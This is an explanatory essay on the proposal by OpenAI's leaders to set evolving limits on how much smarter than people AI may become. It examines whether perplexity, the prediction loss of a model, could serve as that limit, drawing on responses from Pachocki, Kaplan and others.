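The choice of a measure became a policy question on November 30, 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026) quotes this phrase in *People must remain in control of the future* and remarks that it amounts to having no limits. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

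Altman said in December that the aim is for people to still be able to make good predictions about the future, but the proposed metric measures something else.

That yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards progress in AI as mainly progress in compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *log-perplexity*, or loss, is its average surprise per token, ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

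overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
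| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability, but log-perplexity has also been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

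A model's perplexity can be calculated without anyone judging its answers, but the result depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed dataset of its own code that was not used to train its models. A model that was better at predicting novels or medical records could score worse on that code.

Average surprise also depends on the unit of text used. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as a single token, so its surprise per token is ln 4, or 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Its total surprise is the same, but its average per token is 0.69. A limit on surprise per token would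 stop the second model's company first, although its model predicts no better. Measuring surprise per character would solve this, just as naming a reference machine gives Υ a definite value.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. It therefore leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code and accounts for much of its capability. Kaplan also thought that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them to do more reinforcement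 learning instead. Reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves models' answers to hard problems, but Pachocki himself says it does not lower their perplexity, which supports Kaplan's first point.

Perplexity is also a poor scale for a limit "relative to people" because it ranks people too low. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary web text in 2022, they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI had surpassed humans before ChatGPT existed. The distance between a model and a person on the scale is therefore a poor guide to how much smarter the model is in any sense that Altman and Brockman care about.

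The scheme combines several quantities that depend on observers to different degrees.

| Part of the scheme | What determines it | Dependence on an observer |
|---|---|---|
| A model's perplexity | The model, a stated text and a unit | None, once someone has stated the text and unit |
| Whether people can monitor the model | The model, the people and their tools | Varies with the people and their tools |
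| Whether people can predict the future well | The forecasters, the questions and the required accuracy | Varies with the forecasters |
| How far AI may exceed people | A political decision | Consists in the decision itself |

Only perplexity doesn't depend on an observer, and it is the part furthest from Altman's purpose. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which depends as much on the overseers as on the models. Better monitoring tools could therefore move the threshold even if the models don't change, which is what Altman and Brockman intend when they say that the limits should evolve.

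Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign if it reliably tracked people's loss of foresight, as a thermometer can warn of illness without measuring it. Nobody has shown that it does. Pachocki can extrapolate the curve to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what abilities models will have at that point. To test whether perplexity tracks foresight, researchers would have to score forecasters' predictions about each new generation of models and compare the scores with the models' perplexity. Two companies could also train models to the same perplexity and then do very different amounts of reinforcement learning, and people might be able to foresee what one company's models would do but not the other's.
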